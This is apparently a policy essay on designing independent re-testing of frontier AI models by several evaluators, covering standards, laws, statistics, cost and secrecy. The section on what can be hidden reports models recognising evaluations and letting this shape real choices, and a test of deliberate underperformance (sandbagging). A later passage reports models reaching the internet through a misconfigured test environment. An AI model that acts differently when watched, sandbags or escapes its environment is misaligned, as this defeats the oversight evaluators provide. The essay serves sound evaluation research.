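In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, its first best-practice document for outside evaluators. The network advises evaluators to divide a test's questions into three sets: a handful to experiment with, about 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators who tuned and scored on the same questions would tend to overestimate the model. The network also advises evaluators to keep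 full logs, record the exact version of the model and code, and check judge models against human graders.

The document covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out red teaming, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people. Evaluators probably differ most in these areas.

The network built on AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. For a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST fitted statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks to separate sources of variation such as question difficulty. Statistical models of this kind could also include a term for the evaluator, but only if several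 evaluators supplied results.

Developers have published advice too. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring the most a model can do, comparing models or testing safeguards, because each purpose needs a different harness. It recommends that they disclose the harness, the budget and their checks for problems such as rule-breaking. It also asks anyone testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives advice on testing whether a model does the right thing when a request could lead to harm, a kind of test that the network left out.

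Legislators have focused on who may evaluate. A law California enacted in September 2026 lets evaluators apply for state designation (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must tell the state which benchmarks and methods they plan to use, and designated evaluators must report on their methods every year. Developers do not have to hire a designated evaluator. A second law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

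A bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further and require the largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator, which would report to the government at least every six months. The evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That would give evaluators a reason to list every weakness they could think of.

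A bill in the New York State Senate would have the state accredit evaluators, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of independent evaluators, due by November 2026.

| | Standardizes methods | Requires disclosure | Requires a comparison of evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Recommends steps for automated tests | Recommends it | No |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Recommends practices for benchmarks | Recommends it | No |
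| OpenAI playbook | Asks for a minimum harness for its own models | Recommends it | No |
| Anthropic guidance | Recommends practices for safety tests | Recommends it | No |
| California's SB 813 | No, applicants propose their own | Yes, for designated evaluators | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Regulators would set minimum requirements | Yes | No, one evaluator per developer is enough |

Evaluators could follow all of these without anyone learning how much their results depend on who does the evaluating, because each could test a different model. The European Union's code of practice comes closer. The International Network notes that it requires developers' evaluations to be reproducible. But that may only mean that someone else can re-run the same code, which wouldn't show how much results differ between evaluators.

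### Several evaluators and four frozen models

A re-testing programme needs a coordinator that is neither a developer nor one of the evaluators. The coordinator would choose the evaluators, pay them from a common fund and give each the same four frozen models. Two could be ordinary models. The third would have planted capabilities that its trainers had hidden, and the fourth would be the same model without those capabilities.

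Each evaluator would test every model twice. Testing several models separates an evaluator's tendency to score high or low overall from its tendency to score particular models high or low. The second test separates both tendencies from variation between test occasions. With three evaluators and four models, the programme would produce 24 results.

The evaluators also need to answer the same question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a company try to verify or falsify its specific safety claims. Such a claim would make a good brief for a re-test. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't complete a certain 32-step simulated attack with 100 million tokens. Each team would know exactly what to test but could still choose its own prompts, tools and memory.

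Before getting access, each team would file a plan of its methods. It would then run the test twice, first its own way and then with a shared set-up from the coordinator. Differences that remain under the shared set-up would come from mistakes, hosting problems and chance. Suppose the teams' scores have a standard deviation of 6 points with their own methods and 3 with the shared set-up. The variances are 36 and 9, so the teams' choices account for three quarters of the variance in the first run.

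After every team had submitted its results, the teams would grade a sample of one another's transcripts. If they agreed on the grades but had reported very different scores, the difference would come from how they had tested the model. They would then exchange code and look for errors together, as the government institutes did in 2024.

The coordinator should publish the scores from before and after this review. Debugging in the 2024 pilot closed most of the gap on GSM8K, but a decision-maker who hires one evaluator gets a result that no other team has debugged. The original gap is therefore a better estimate of how far off that result might be.

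### What can be hidden, and from whom

Other teams' results are the easiest thing to hide, because the coordinator can hold them until everyone has finished. But the International Network's standard advice is for evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores, to make sure they haven't received a faulty copy of the model. The check is sensible, though a team that keeps adjusting its set-up until its results match the developer's is no longer independent. To avoid this, the coordinator could check the copies itself, or the teams could run the check on a benchmark outside the programme.

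The evaluators can know that some models have planted capabilities without knowing which ones. Graders don't need to know which model or team produced a transcript. The people running the tests are harder to blind, because they may recognise a well-known model by its style and may need to know which model it is to tune their harness.

The developer has to supply the models, so it will know about the re-test. But if all requests go through the coordinator, the developer can't tell which team sent them and has less opportunity to favour one. Test questions can also stay hidden from developers. NIST has started a programme that keeps them hidden, initially for models that handle images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

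Nobody can reliably hide from a model that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of its audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. Anthropic said little about how this changed the model's behaviour.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples from this test, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition, according to OpenAI. Any error that this awareness caused would affect every evaluator's results.

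### How many evaluators

The error in an average depends on the number of evaluators, *n*, and the number of times each one runs the test, *r*:

variance of the average = (level variance + pattern variance + repeat variance / r) / n

Suppose the standard deviations are 5 points for level, 3 for pattern and 2 for repeats (these figures are invented). A single result from one evaluator has a typical error of √(25 + 9 + 4), or about 6.2 points. If the same evaluator runs the test three times and averages the results, only the repeats term shrinks, and the error is still about 5.9 points. Averaging one run from each of three evaluators reduces the error to about 3.6 points.

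The last column gives the chance that the average wrongly puts a model above a safety threshold when the model's true score is 5 points below it. This assumes that errors follow a normal distribution.

| Design | Typical error (points) | Chance of a false crossing |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, one run | 6.2 | 21% |
| One evaluator, three runs | 5.9 | 20% |
| Two evaluators, one run each | 4.4 | 13% |
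| Three evaluators, one run each | 3.6 | 8% |
| Three evaluators, three runs each | 3.4 | 7% |
| Nine evaluators, one run each | 2.1 | Under 1% |

Three evaluators who each run the test once misclassify models much less often than one evaluator who runs it three times. For a model 5 points above the threshold, the chance of wrongly placing it below is 8% with three evaluators and 21% with one.

Measuring evaluator variance itself takes more evaluators. The standard error of an estimated standard deviation, as a share of its true value, is roughly

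1 / √(2 × (n − 1))

which is 50% for three evaluators and 25% for nine. If three evaluators' scores had a standard deviation of 6.2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true figure would run from about 3 to 39 points. With nine evaluators, it would run from about 4 to 12. A regulator could therefore make a better decision with three evaluators and still have little idea how much evaluators differ in general.

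The programme could estimate the spread between evaluators over several rounds. Four panels of three would do this about as well as one panel of nine, provided that each panel consisted of different evaluators. If the same three took part every time, the extra rounds would give more information about how their results differ on particular models, but there would still be only three evaluators from which to estimate how much evaluators' results differ overall.

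The results could also help correct later results from a single evaluator. If one evaluator's scores averaged 4 points above the panel's across the four shared models, readers could subtract 4 points from its next result. In the 24-result design, with the same invented figures, this correction would cut the typical error from 6.2 to about 4.8 points. It works only while the gap between the evaluator and the panel stays the same. A tight token limit would change that gap, because it holds back newer models most.

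### When to average and when to take the strongest result

Averaging the teams' results works well for comparing models, because errors in both directions partly cancel out. But if a regulator wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all, one verified success is enough to show that it can, however many other teams fail.

Treating the highest score in the same way would be a mistake. The table below shows the chance of a wrong verdict under three rules, using the same invented figures. In the first two columns, evaluators' scores are right on average. In the last two, poor elicitation makes every evaluator's score 5 points too low on average.

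| Score compared with the threshold | Right on average, model 5 points below | Right on average, model 5 points above | Too low, model 5 points below | Too low, model 5 points above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator's score | 21% | 21% | 5% | 50% |
| Average of three | 8% | 8% | Under 1% | 50% |
| Highest of three | 50% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

If the scores are right on average, taking the highest one would wrongly put the safer model above the threshold half the time. If all the scores are too low, averaging them misses the more capable model half the time, however many evaluators take part. In that case, taking the highest score misses the more capable model less often but causes more false alarms.

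A confirmed success avoids much of this trade-off because it is an observation of the model doing the task, not an estimate with random error. Someone outside the successful team should still check that the success was genuine, and this matters more as the number of evaluators grows. If each has a 2% chance of wrongly recording a success, the chance that at least one does is 6% with three evaluators and 17% with nine.

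A second team should also try to repeat the success on the frozen model, but failing to do so wouldn't disprove it. If a model succeeds in 10% of runs, a team needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing at least one success. The original transcript is therefore better evidence than a few failed repeats.

Once evaluators have established that a model can do something, the average becomes useful again because it shows how often the model succeeds. OpenAI suggests considering the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. For example, if a run costs $60 and one in 20 succeeds, an attacker would pay about $1,200 per success, which many attackers could afford.

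In red teaming, the useful result is the combined list of confirmed attacks, including those that only one team found.

### Cost

Computing would be a modest part of the cost for many tests. UK AISI's hacking tests average about $10 a run. At that price, a test of 100 tasks with five attempts each would cost $5,000. Running it twice on four models would cost $40,000 per evaluator, or $120,000 for three.

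Staff time is harder to find. METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or about 27.5 weeks of one person's work. Three independent assessments of the same question would take more than a year and a half of one person's time. Having one team collect the evidence and others judge it separately would take less staff time, but it would measure only differences in judgment.

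A developer doesn't need three evaluators for every model. With the invented figures, a model whose true score is 15 points below the threshold has less than a 1% chance of crossing it in one evaluator's test. The coordinator could start with one evaluator and bring in two more if the score came close to the threshold. It should also re-test some of the other models at random, as the checkers did with auditors' readings in Gujarat, so that no evaluator can be sure of avoiding a second test. UK AISI summarises similar advice from the French evaluation institute, which recommends first working out which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision.

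Re-testing is a poor use of money if developers ignore the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looked at 179 outside findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company publicly linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator. If three evaluators agreed on a finding, the company would find it harder to dismiss as a product of one team's methods, but it still wouldn't have to act.

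Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. One per cent of that combined minimum would be $20 million. Anthropic also acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. If developers paid for a re-testing programme, the coordinator would need to control the money so that no developer could reward a lenient evaluator.

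### Too few evaluators

Even an evaluator with enough money may not have enough qualified people. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's team inside Anthropic has six members. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, but these evaluators may cover different risks.

A panel of nine is probably unrealistic for biological weapons or scheming, but easier to imagine for automated tests and ordinary software tasks, where universities and commercial firms could take part. Newcomers could begin with older models that established evaluators had already tested, as long as the coordinator kept the original results private. This would give the newcomers practice and take little of the established teams' time.

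A re-testing programme would also help regulators decide which evaluators to trust. Under SB 813, California must publish criteria for designating evaluators by January 2028 and must consider their technical expertise. It could ask applicants to test the same reference model, which would provide better evidence of competence than a description of their methods. The state would have to reward accuracy rather than agreement with the majority, since the majority can be wrong. It could do this by using a model with deliberately planted capabilities and checking applicants' results against them.

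### Secrecy and dangerous material

A developer that controls publication can distort a comparison of evaluators without editing any of their reports. Suppose three evaluators score a model at 40, 50 and 60, and the developer blocks the report with the highest score. The average published score falls from 50 to 45, and the standard deviation falls from 10 to about 7. The model would look less capable and the evaluators would look more consistent than if all three reports had been published.

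Developers have recently accepted some limits on this control. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to the company's comments but did not change their conclusions. Under the new arrangement, METR can publish without a veto, according to Boero. In a re-test, evaluators should also send their results to the coordinator before the developer comments on them. Otherwise, the same comments could pull every team towards the developer's view.

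Anthropic says it can't publish safety information that would help malicious actors or that is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. A comparison of evaluators needs less disclosure than a full safety report. The coordinator could publish each team's score and the spread of scores, withhold the tasks, and call the teams A, B and C. Readers would learn how far to trust a single result, although the field is so small that they might guess which team was which.

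Evaluators would still need to share sensitive transcripts with one another to explain why their results differ. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute recommends that published reports describe their purpose and methods openly but withhold dangerous datasets and the details of attacks on safeguards. A re-testing programme could follow the same rule. The capabilities it plants in models should also be harmless, such as writing in an invented programming language, to avoid creating another model that can explain how to make a weapon.

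The tests themselves can cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in the three break-ins the company found in July, a misconfigured third-party test environment let models without their usual cyber safeguards reach the internet. Repeating dangerous tests at several organisations creates more chances for such a mistake. If each site had a 1% chance of a serious leak, the chance of at least one would be about 3% with three sites and 9% with nine.

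If all the evaluators worked at a single secure site, there would be fewer environments to protect. But a fault at that site could affect every team's results, as the set-up error in Zero Energy affected all of UK AISI's runs.

### Changing models

Developers update and retire models quickly, while a careful re-test may take months, so its results may arrive too late to inform a release decision. Its estimates of how much evaluators differ would still be useful for the next model if the tests and the models' behaviour hadn't changed too much.

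The developer would have to keep the old version available with the same safeguards and settings. Evaluators can verify this most easily with open-weight models, because each team can download the files and confirm that they are identical. The teams would also need to use the same hosting software. The International Network notes that a model's answers can change between runs even at a temperature of zero, so some variation would remain.

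It would be simplest to start with open-weight models and automated tests, but a programme that stopped there would miss most of the work that safety decisions depend on, such as red teaming and tests of agents. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* suggests that the scope of New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

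### Shared tools and shared errors

The International Network recommends common software for running tests because it reduces coding errors and makes results easier to replicate. OpenAI's request that evaluators use Codex for a baseline should prevent some very weak tests. But if all the teams use the same tool, a weakness in it will affect all their results.

The earlier figures show how misleading this could be. Suppose the harness causes most of the 5-point level differences, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the team's other habits cause the rest, with a standard deviation of 3 (the squares add, so 16 + 9 = 25). Assume pattern and repeat errors stay the same.

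| | Three teams with different harnesses | Three teams with the same harness |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread between teams (points) | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Typical error of their average (points) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Chance of a false crossing for a model 5 points below | 8% | 15% |

The teams with the same harness agree more closely, but their average is less accurate. Someone who judged the programme by agreement alone would think the shared harness had improved it.

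Running each test with both the team's own tools and a shared set-up guards against this, but only if the teams' own tools are really different. Two evaluators may use harnesses that have different names but are built on the same code, or use the same judge model to grade the answers. The coordinator should therefore ask which software, judge models and test questions each team used, and try to choose teams that don't all depend on the same ones. If every team depends on the same tool, tests on models with planted capabilities could still show what that tool causes the teams to miss.
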